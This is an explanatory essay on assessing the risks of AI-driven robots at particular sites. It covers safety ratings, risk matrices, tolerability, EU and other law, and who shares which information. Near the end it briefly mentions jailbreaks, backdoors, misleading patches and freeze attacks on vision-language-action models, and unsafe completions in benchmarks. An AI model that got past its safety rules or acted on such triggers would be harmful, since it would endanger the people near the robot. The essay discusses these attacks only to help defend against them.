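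They used the scheme for cars in ISO 26262, which grades severity, exposure and controllability. The table follows the account of the 2011 edition in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017).

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
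| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe, possibly life-threatening | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | No such class | Almost every drive | No such class |

Exposure here means how often a driving situation occurs, not how often people are within reach. Controllability is similar to avoidance: it is whether the driver or another person at risk can prevent the harm.

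Together, the three classes determine a rating. The lowest rating, QM (quality management), means that ISO 26262 adds no requirements of its own. Above it are four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A (the least strict) to D (the strictest). When every class is 1 or higher, adding the three class numbers gives the same ratings as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The scheme has no class for the failure rate, because the rating determines how thoroughly engineers have to guard against the failure.

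Pandey and colleagues derived six safety goals for the depot. Low speed means under 10 mph, and high speed means 10 to 25 mph.

| Safety goal | Low speed, restricted access | High speed, restricted access | High speed, open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles and avoids them | QM | QM | B |
| Van brakes to a full stop | QM | QM | B |
| Van keeps to limits on speed and acceleration | A | A | C |
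| Van and depot stay in contact | QM | QM | A |
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

The middle column separates the effect of speed from that of access. When the vans go faster but access stays restricted, only two ratings rise, each by one step. When pedestrians are then also allowed to walk anywhere, all six rise, five of them by two steps.

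Speed may matter more than this suggests. QM covers every total up to 6, so a higher speed could raise a goal's total from 4 to 6 without changing its rating. Pandey and colleagues also give no ratings for low speed with open access, so their results don't show whether letting people in would raise all six ratings if the vans kept below 10 mph.

The analysis starts from component faults, such as a loss of braking or a broken radio link, not from test findings about an AI model. Someone assessing a robot can copy the idea of rating one system under several conditions, but not the ratings themselves. The paper also gives only the final rating for each goal and condition, without the three classes behind it, so readers cannot check how the team reached that rating.

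One of its calculations is wrong. A van has to stop if it loses contact with the depot for more than 3 seconds. The team chose this limit because it calculated that a van at 15 mph would cover 10 metres in that time, which is the range of the van's sensors. The van would cover about 20 metres. At 15 mph, the limit should be about 1.5 seconds, or less once braking distance is included. The van's obstacle detection would still be working, but a depot that copied the 3-second limit would let vans drive twice their sensor range without instructions.

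### Why different judgements can both be right

According to Li and colleagues, the settings where VLAs are coming into use include factories, homes and health care, so assessors at very different sites may receive the same test report. The argument that they can properly reach different judgements has five premises:

1. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.
2. A test of the robot measures only one part of that probability, the conditional failure rate.
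3. The rest of the probability, and the severity, depend on facts about the site.
4. Those facts differ between sites.
5. An assessor should judge the risk, not the weakness by itself.

If all five are true, two assessors can start from the same report, make no mistakes and still disagree about whether to use the robot.

The definition of risk is uncontroversial, but the failure rate can change with the bench, the camera or the gripper as well as the robot. The same robot can therefore fail at different rates at different sites, which is another reason one test result can lead to different risk judgements.

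Assessors should judge the risk rather than the weakness, although a critic might say that an arm that makes a dangerous mistake in 80% of trials is defective and that no customer should accept it. That is a good reason for the developer to fix the arm, because the developer also sells to kitchens and wards. But the packing firm is deciding only about its own hall, where a better arm would spare the workers 1.6 harmless bumps a year. The machinery standards also base the decision on risk. ISO 13849-1, as quoted by the Finnish research centre VTT, defines risk evaluation as a judgement, based on a risk analysis, about whether risk reduction has met its objectives.

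However, a manager who wants a quick approval could misuse this argument by citing "local conditions". To help prevent this, every difference between two judgements must be explained by a named fact about one of the sites, which somebody else can check.

The kitchen and the ward pass this test. The kitchen has about 3.3 times as many harmful events. Its arm meets the trigger 200 times a year and the ward's arm 20 times, which accounts for a factor of ten. People are in reach 30% of the time in the kitchen and 50% on the ward, and they fail to avoid harm 50% and 90% of the time. Multiplying the ratios gives

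10 × (0.3 / 0.5) × (0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 3.3

so the named facts explain the whole difference. "Our staff are careful" would fail the test unless someone had counted the loaded trays and found fewer of them.

Assessors can also rate each other's sites. If the kitchen's assessor rates the packing hall as high a risk as the kitchen, but the hall's own assessor rates it low, they disagree about the same site, and at least one of them needs to reconsider.

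### When assessors disagree about the same site

Experts often rate the same system differently. Khastgir and colleagues asked three groups of four people with experience of car safety assessments to rate a small driverless pod. The pod had a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel. The groups considered two events: the pod hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod braking for no reason.

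In the first round, the ratings ranged from A to C for the collision and from QM to B for the braking. Some participants then changed groups. In the second round, two groups rated the collision C and the third rated it QM, which would impose no ISO 26262 requirements.

The researchers next handed out rules for severity and controllability, with thresholds for speed, distance and time to a collision. The groups still gave three different ratings for each event. In the fourth and last round, after members had changed groups again, all the groups rated the unexpected braking A, but one had put it in a higher severity class than the others. Differences in the other classes must have cancelled this out.

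The researchers set no rules for exposure because they expected everybody to choose the highest class. For the collision, though, exposure ratings varied more than severity or controllability ratings. The groups disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about the pod and its surroundings. A written list of site facts would remove the disagreement that came from imagining different sites. Khastgir and colleagues also mention that carmakers have a reason to prefer low ratings, because high ones make development more expensive, and a list would not change that. Because the workshop had only three groups, it is better evidence that experts disagree than of how much they usually disagree.

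Scoring software flaws has the same problem. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 users of CVSS 3.1 to score common types of flaw. They concentrated on metrics that depend little on where the software runs, such as whether an attack needs an unwitting user's help. The participants still scored the flaws inconsistently. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% changed their severity ratings.

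Facts about a site can't explain why someone changes their mind about an unchanged flaw. The researchers deliberately looked for flaws and metrics that cause trouble, so disagreement may be less common in everyday scoring. They also found that inconsistent scores had more to do with the metrics than with people's experience or knowledge of the documentation, so clearer categories might help more than choosing more senior assessors.

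### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority such as "low" or "high" to each pair of categories. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the same rating to very different risks. For example, if "occasional" means one to ten events a year, the packing hall's 1.6 events a year and the ward's 7.2 are both "occasional".

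A risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a site's matrix divides likelihood at 50% a year and severity at 50 days off work. A risk is low if it is below both limits, medium if it is above only one, and high if it is above both.

| Accident | Chance in a year | Days off work | Average days lost a year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped carton hits someone | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |
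| Someone falls over a cable | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| Severe burn | 5% | 70 | 3.5 | Medium |

The fall causes four times as many lost working days as either of the other accidents, but gets the lowest rating. Cox found that a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than random choice when more severe accidents are less frequent. Workplaces with many dropped cartons and few severe burns fit this description.

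Specialists disagree about whether to use risk matrices. Cox advises using them with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices entirely with fully quantitative methods. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of 30 papers that promote matrices, discusses further flaws such as centring bias, the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale.

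A figure such as "24 harmful events a year" can also mislead, because it sounds exact even if nobody knows q to within a factor of ten. The assessor should therefore give the range as well. If head office or an insurer requires a matrix, she can fill it in and attach the estimates used for each cell. A reader could then see that two "medium" risks differ by a factor of five.

### Language models as assessors

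A firm might hope a language model would rate risks more consistently than people do. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, on risk assessments from real car projects. All 3,000 cases in their benchmark involve a vehicle that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models had to describe what could happen and then choose the classes that determine the rating.

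Most models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing how the accident would happen was 0.2. The models often omitted details that affect whether the driver can avoid a crash, such as a downhill road or the distance to the car in front.

The models' ratings were poor. The best model scored 0.261 on macro-F1, a measure that gives rare and common ratings equal weight and has a maximum of 1. A few fixed rules based on details such as speed and road type scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompting method. In one test case, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers judged the collision easy to avoid and rated the case B. A model put it in the class for situations that are hardest to control, which raised the rating to D.

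Excessive caution of this kind wastes money, but underrating a risk is more dangerous. When Wu and colleagues gave the models a few examples and asked for an answer, the models assigned QM to 14.9% of cases that the engineers had rated A, B or C. When the researchers also asked the models to write out their reasoning first, this share rose to 41.0%. A buyer could easily mistake the longer explanation for a more careful assessment.

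The engineers' ratings are themselves judgements. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of them, which seems much closer agreement than the groups in the pod workshop reached. However, the reviewers were checking ratings that other engineers had already written down, and people agree more easily when they check existing ratings than when they produce their own. Another team might have agreed with the models in some cases, but that could not explain why so many more ratings dropped to QM when only the prompt changed. The benchmark covers one malfunction in cars, so models might do better or worse with kitchen robots. For now, an assessor could reasonably ask a model to suggest hazards she has overlooked, but should choose the ratings herself.

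### What risk is tolerable

Two assessors who agree on every number may still disagree about whether a kitchen should accept 0.8 burns or cuts a year. British law requires employers to reduce many risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An employer may therefore have to pay for a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents. HSE considers £1 million clearly too much to spend on sparing five employees bruised knees, but not on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

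This rule can require a barrier at one site and not at another. Suppose a barrier costs £2,000 and lasts five years. In the kitchen it would prevent 116 burns and cuts over that time, at about £17 each, so the owner could hardly justify not installing it. If the packing firm used the same barrier to halve the time its workers are within reach, it would prevent four bumps from foam blocks, at £500 each, and the firm could reasonably decline to install it.

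HSE also divides risks into three regions. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents are possible, operators must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle region, they must show that the risk is ALARP. For a broadly acceptable risk, following up-to-date codes and good practice may be enough. The consultancy Risktec gives limits that hazardous industries generally use for an individual's annual risk of death.

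| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These limits cover every way the work or site might kill someone, so one weakness in one robot should account for only a small part of the risk they allow. They apply only to deaths, so they do not set an acceptable number of burns.

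A leaflet from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2013) describes a tolerable risk as one that people live with to secure a benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it further when they can. An "acceptable" risk is one that society will take as it is. The leaflet also allows different criteria for different groups. Patients have not chosen to work beside a robot, so a hospital might apply the public's risk limit to its robot, even if a restaurant uses the limit for workers.

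An assessor can also compare the robot with how the work is done now. HSE expects employers to follow recognised good practice or show that their own measures control the risk at least as well. There may be no recognised practice for kitchen robots yet, but cooks already carry trays and sometimes burn themselves. If cooks burn themselves six times a year, a robot that causes 24 burns and cuts a year is worse, while one behind a barrier that causes 0.8 a year is probably an improvement.

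The comparison has to include everyone affected. If the robot carries hot trays past a dishwasher who never used to go near them, his risk rises while the cooks' risk falls. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* calls for offsetting such added risk against the benefits. If a £2,000 barrier would prevent most of the remaining burns, the owner has not reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, even if there are already fewer burns than before the robot arrived.

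### Rare and grave harm

In the risk matrix example, the dropped carton and the severe burn each lead to the loss of 3.5 working days a year on average, but few people would regard them as equal. Someone hit by a carton is back at work within a week, whereas a severe burn can disfigure a person or end a career, and the average doesn't account for either of those outcomes.

The average for a rare harm is also harder to check. With the barrier in place, the kitchen should have about one severe burn every 62 years, so about 98% of years would pass without one. If the true rate were five times higher, 92% of years would still have no severe burn. A manager could go a whole career without learning whether the estimate was right, so she has to examine the assumptions behind it instead of waiting for accidents to test it.

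The risk to each person can also be within the limit when deaths are still likely across many sites. Suppose one in 1,000 harmful events on the ward kills the patient, which gives 0.0072 deaths a year. If the ward treats 500 patients a year, each has a risk of about 1 in 70,000, well within the limit for the public. If it treated twice as many patients for half as long, each patient's risk would halve, but the expected number of deaths would be the same. A hospital group with robots on 200 such wards should expect 1.4 deaths a year, so it needs to consider the total as well as the risk to each patient.

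Focusing on rare disasters can take money from preventing common injuries that do more damage overall. In the matrix example, a site that spent its whole budget on preventing burns would still lose 14 days a year to the loose cable. This is a fair reason not to treat every imaginable disaster as urgent, but it doesn't justify merging severe and light injuries into one figure. If a lid on the pan stopped only the light splashes, the kitchen's harmful events would drop from 24 a year to about 5, but the cooks would suffer just as many severe burns.

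## Who makes the judgement, and when it must be made again

No single party has all the information needed to estimate how often the kitchen robot will burn someone. The developer knows the conditional failure rate for the versions and set-ups it tested. The integrator knows how high the camera sits, how fast the arm moves and how long it takes to stop. The restaurant, as the deployer, knows how many trays its cooks need, what they leave on them and who works beside the bench.

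One firm can have more than one of these roles. ISO (2025) treats an industrial robot as an incomplete machine, so somebody has to fit it with a gripper, install it and assess the result. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a column from a robot maker, points out that customers who buy and assemble the equipment themselves also have to meet the requirements of ISO 10218-2. A restaurant that bolts an arm to its own bench is therefore both the integrator and the deployer, whether or not its owner knows about the standard.

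### What each has to tell the others

| Information | Who supplies it | Example from the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, with their triggers | Developer | The arm pulled out trays with something on top in 48 of 60 trials |
| Assumptions about use | Developer and integrator | Staff call for one tray at a time, and the camera stays where it is |
| Excluded uses | Developer | No open containers of hot liquid |
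| Required safeguards | Developer and integrator | A rack with no room for a pan on top of a tray |
| Residual risks | Developer and integrator | The arm may still knock over a pan beside the rack |
| Site facts | Deployer | 1% of trays are loaded, and a cook is in reach 30% of the time |
| Changes | All three | A new model version, a longer gripper, a moved bench |
| Incidents and near misses | Deployer | A cook caught a sliding pan during Friday dinner |

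Details can get lost as test results are passed on. If the integrator tells the restaurant only that the robot "passed its safety tests", the manager has no reason to count loaded trays. Unstated assumptions can also cause problems. The developer may assume that trays are empty, the integrator that staff will clear them, and the manager that the robot can see what is on them. Each assumption sounds reasonable, but together they result in nobody clearing the trays.

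Reports from deployers matter because a single site has too few incidents to show a pattern. Suppose one kind of spill happens once every five years in an average kitchen. A manager has about an 82% chance of seeing none in a given year, and may dismiss the first one as bad luck. A developer with robots in 200 such kitchens should hear of about 40 a year if the kitchens report them, but some won't for fear of a lawsuit. Ando adds that a robot's logs may contain personal data, floor plans and details of a customer's processes, and suggests techniques that let sites pool what they learn without sharing the raw records.

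### Duties under European law

From 20 January 2027, the main product law for most working robots in Europe will be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers must assess the risks of a machine's intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must first remove hazards or reduce risks through design, then add protective measures, and then tell users about the risks that remain. They must also make it possible for users to test the safety functions.

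This order limits how much a manufacturer can leave to the deployer. Suppose the manual forbids putting anything on a tray. A cook who does so is misusing the robot, but the misuse is reasonably foreseeable because cooks often put things on trays. The manufacturer must still design for loaded trays, as far as the state of the art allows.

The integrator is often the manufacturer in law. A bare robot arm that cannot do a particular job until somebody builds it into a larger machine is "partly completed machinery". Its maker has to supply assembly instructions and meet the requirements that apply to the arm on its own, and the firm that completes the machine is responsible for the rest. A restaurant that builds a robot station for its own use has the same responsibility as that firm.

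A business that only uses the finished machine has hardly any duties under the Regulation, which lets member states set their own rules to protect people during installation and use. EU law on safety at work separately requires employers to assess the risks to their workers, which in a restaurant covers the cooks but not the diners.

The EU's AI Act sets further duties for "high-risk" systems, but most of them will not apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for certain uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the products they cover directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to the Northern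 Ireland Assembly, these must include risk management, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

Manufacturers gain from the change because, in principle, they will not need a separate conformity assessment (a formal check against the legal requirements) under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that AI now does jobs mechanical safeguards used to do, so its failure can kill or seriously injure workers. Whether workers lose any protection will depend on how the Commission writes the new requirements, which must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

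The list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over includes the rules on instructions for deployers, so restaurants should learn of known circumstances in which a robot is dangerous. But the list omits Articles 26 and 25, which would help with a site assessment. Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, to monitor the system, and to report serious incidents to its provider, usually the developer. Article 25 covers firms that turn somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must tell such a firm about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use. An integrator needs much the same information and access from the developer of a VLA,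 and will have to secure them by contract.

The new AI requirements may not apply to some robots. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if, among other things, the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs safety functions. If the kitchen robot's VLA only fetches trays and a conventional controller stops the robot, the manufacturer may be able to do the assessment itself. No outside body would then have to examine the part of the system with the weakness that spills the oil.

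### Workplace law and voluntary standards

Outside Europe's product laws, the main rules are an international standard for integrators, national laws on safety at work, and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Whoever integrates an industrial robot | A risk assessment, safeguards and information for the user | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
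| US Occupational Safety and Health Act | Employers | A workplace free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm | Binding |
| Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act | Businesses that use equipment, and those that design, make, import or supply it | Removing or reducing risks as far as reasonably practicable | Binding everywhere except Victoria, which has its own law |
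| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that adopts it | Documenting the setting where the AI will be used, and assessing risks in that context | Voluntary |

ISO limits the integrator's assessment to misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, so an integrator who doesn't know that cooks stack pans on trays may leave that misuse out.

The US duty protects employees, not patients or diners. A developer's warning about loaded trays could help to prove that the hazard was "recognised", which encourages careful employers to act on it but may discourage careless ones from asking about hazards. Australian law comes closer to the sharing of information that a site assessment needs, because manufacturers must do the testing necessary to show that their equipment is safe and pass on the results. NIST's framework includes a warning that risks measured in a laboratory may differ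 from those in actual use, but organisations must decide who will check for this.

In the Failure-First post, Wedd claims that no jurisdiction requires adversarial testing of embodied AI before it works near people. This is literally true of these EU, US and Australian laws, since none of them names such a test for robots. But manufacturers still have related duties. From January 2027, EU rules will require control systems, where the risks call for it, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation. A manufacturer could hardly demonstrate this without trying some such attacks. The AI Act's article on robustness also covers inputs designed to make a model fail, and the Commission has to reflect that article in the machinery rules by August 2028. Wedd doesn't list the laws he checked, so his claim about the rest of the world is unverified.

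A legal requirement would achieve little if the testers could not recognise danger. Failure-First's most advanced evaluator classified 45% of its scenarios involving physical danger as completely benign.

### Should the deployer make the final decision?

The case for leaving the decision to the deployer is that only the deployer can count loaded trays and see who stands beside the arm. The deployer can also change how people work. A developer approving every kitchen from another country would have to guess or rely on what the restaurant reported.

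Critics answer that a restaurant owner may not know how to interpret a failure rate, or whether it still holds when the camera angle changes. An owner who has paid for the robot also has a reason to play down a bad finding. The critics want the developer to design for the worst site the robot might end up in, or refuse to supply some sites. But developers earn money from each sale, so they also have a reason to play down bad findings. Wedd claims that no institution combines expertise in evaluating AI with expertise in physical safety. If he is even roughly right, neither the owner nor the developer can fully assess the risk alone.

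Whether to set a general rule or let each deployer decide depends largely on how often deployers misjudge their sites and what the precaution costs. Suppose a developer supplies 100 kitchens and 100 packing halls like those in the earlier example, and the deployers choose to install barriers in 90 of the kitchens but not in the other ten or in any of the halls. Together, those ten kitchens will have about 4.6 more severe injuries a year than they would with barriers. At £2,000 for a barrier that lasts five years, requiring one at every site would cost an extra £44,000 a year, or about £9,500 for each severe injury prevented. This is a strong argument for a general rule, even though most deployers judged correctly. If the precaution were instead a slower arm that cost each hall £50,000 a year in lost output, preventing each severe injury would cost over £1 million, and the halls' operators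 would have good reason to object.

A developer could keep most of the benefit by requiring a barrier unless counts and trials at the site show that it isn't needed. IBF Solutions describes a similar choice in ISO 10218-2, where designers can either adopt the default performance level for a safety function or carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. Someone who gains nothing from the approval, such as a workplace inspector, should check the counts.

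Refusing to supply a site makes sense when the developer hasn't tested the robot anywhere similar and a mistake could be fatal. Without any trials near patients, a developer can't give a hospital a reliable failure rate, however well the hospital knows its wards. Refusal is hard to enforce, though, because a warehouse can sell its robot to a restaurant. The developer could keep the ability to disable robots remotely, but the connection this requires would give attackers another possible way to break in.

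### Homes without an assessor

In a private home, there is usually no integrator, and the deployer may be a parent setting up the robot. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots to become part of daily life in 5 to 10 years. Developers therefore have some time to work out how to assess homes.

The existing rules fit homes badly. ISO 10218-2 does not cover consumer products. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and it is not obvious whether a general-purpose robot counts as an appliance. Where the Regulation does apply, manufacturers must give non-professional users the essential safety information on paper. But unlike a business, a householder who substantially modifies a robot for their own use does not take on a manufacturer's duties, so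 nobody has to reassess the robot if, for example, the householder fits a knife to its gripper.

The developer therefore has to do most of the assessment in advance, for homes it will never see. It has to plan for unusual homes as well as average ones. If one home in 1,000 has a cot under a shelf that the robot uses, a developer with 50,000 customers should expect about 50 such homes.

The developer could ask about children and stairs when the owner sets up the robot, and keep risky tasks switched off until the household has completed a trial, for example with cold water instead of hot soup. But the answers may soon be out of date if, say, a couple without children have grandchildren to stay at weekends. It is safer to design the robot on the assumption that a child may be present than to rely on setup answers given months earlier.

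In some homes, the deployer is better equipped to assess the risk. A care agency that supplies a robot can send someone to inspect the rooms, and can repeat the visit when the client's health changes.

### What reopens the judgement

A change in the robot or the site rarely invalidates the whole assessment. The assessor can keep the figures that do not depend on what changed.

| Change | What usually remains valid | What to check again |
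|---|---|---|
| Model update | Counts of tasks, loaded trays and people in reach; physical guards | Failure rates, and any safeguard that relies on the model |
| New task or tool | Results for the old tasks with the old tool | Triggers, failure rates and hazards of the new task; how far the new tool reaches |
| Changed layout | The number of tasks; what the robot handles | Failure rates with the new heights and camera views; who comes within reach |
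| Different people | Failure rates, if instructions and habits stay the same | Time in reach, ability to escape, severity, and how people stack things and word requests |
| New attack | The estimate for ordinary use | Who could carry it out, what it allows and which safeguards stop it |
| Near miss | Figures that the event does not call into question | The link in the chain that worked differently from what the assessor expected |

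A model update can raise or lower the failure rate even if the kitchen's trays and cooks stay the same. Extra training nearly eliminated unsafe completions in HazardArena, and a bad update could do the reverse. If an update raised the failure rate with loaded trays from almost zero to 10%, 20 staged trials would have a 12% chance of showing no failures, and 60 trials would have about a 0.2% chance. Running 60 trials for each monthly update would mean 720 a year, which few restaurants could manage. The developer could run most of them on a copy of the kitchen's set-up and let the restaurant delay each update until the results are in.

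Assessors should not wait for the law to require a new assessment. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a business that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A software update the manufacturer planned does not qualify, even if the robot then spills more oil. The manufacturer's other duties still continue after such an update.

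New attacks can make part of an assessment out of date even if the site hasn't changed. Li and colleagues describe how research on VLAs has expanded from early jailbreaks, which use wording to get a model past its safety rules, to backdoors, misleading patches and attacks that make a robot freeze. The estimate for ordinary use still holds unless the attack reveals a weakness that could also be triggered by accident. For example, if a printed pattern makes a robot misread a tray, the assessor should check whether any packaging in the kitchen has the same effect.

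Near misses help to test the estimate. With its barrier in place, the kitchen robot is expected to act unsafely with someone in reach about 1.6 times a year. If that is right, there is about a 12% chance of at least one such event in the first month and a 0.8% chance of at least two. One could be bad luck, though its cause is still worth investigating. After two, the assessor should suspect that a figure behind the estimate is wrong, perhaps because cooks have started reaching round the barrier.

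Some changes happen too gradually for anyone to notice and ask for a new assessment. For example, the share of loaded trays could rise from 1% to 3% over a year as the menu changes. The assessment therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of triggers.

### One measure for model, body, site and updates

In the preprint *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes to evaluate "deployment intelligence", which covers the model together with the robot's body, the site, the people who work with the robot, its safety systems and the way the organisation governs it. The scores fall into four groups: task success; technical matters such as set-up and reliability; the human labour and organisation that the robot needs; and safety, security, governance and readiness for updates.

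Ando advises against averaging all the scores, because success at tasks could then hide a dangerous weakness. Five of them act as gates: safety, security, governance, update readiness and awareness of the site's limits. A simple version of such a measure would be

readiness = 0, if any gate score is below its threshold

readiness = weighted average of the other scores, if every gate score reaches its threshold

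Suppose a robot scores 0.9 on four gates and 0.2 on the fifth, update readiness. Its average gate score is 0.76, but its overall readiness is zero because each gate has a threshold of 0.6.

Ando suggests collecting the evidence by adding several phases to existing robot benchmarks, including the transfer to a second site. In an update phase, testers would check whether a new model, prompt, map or safety monitor had made the robot less capable, slower or less safe. They would also test the robot with a lost network connection, a low battery or too few staff.

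Ando has not tested the measure, and acknowledges that it lacks large-scale validation and universal thresholds. The missing thresholds are a serious gap, because the robot in the example would pass if the update-readiness threshold were 0.1. Ando describes a study that could prove the measure wrong. Researchers would score robots at the start of their pilots, then count how often people had to step in, adjusting for hours of operation. If robots with better scores needed as much help as those with worse scores, the measure would have to change.

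Even a validated readiness score could not replace a risk estimate for the site. A kitchen with hot oil would need a stricter safety threshold than a hall full of foam, and whoever set the thresholds would need to know the risk at each site.

Ando also proposes a short evidence card, which developers could adopt without agreeing on any thresholds. The card records the number of trials, the human interventions, the safety monitor and the update status, and lists what nobody measured. A kitchen manager could then see at once that the trials did not include hot liquids, or that they took place before the latest update.
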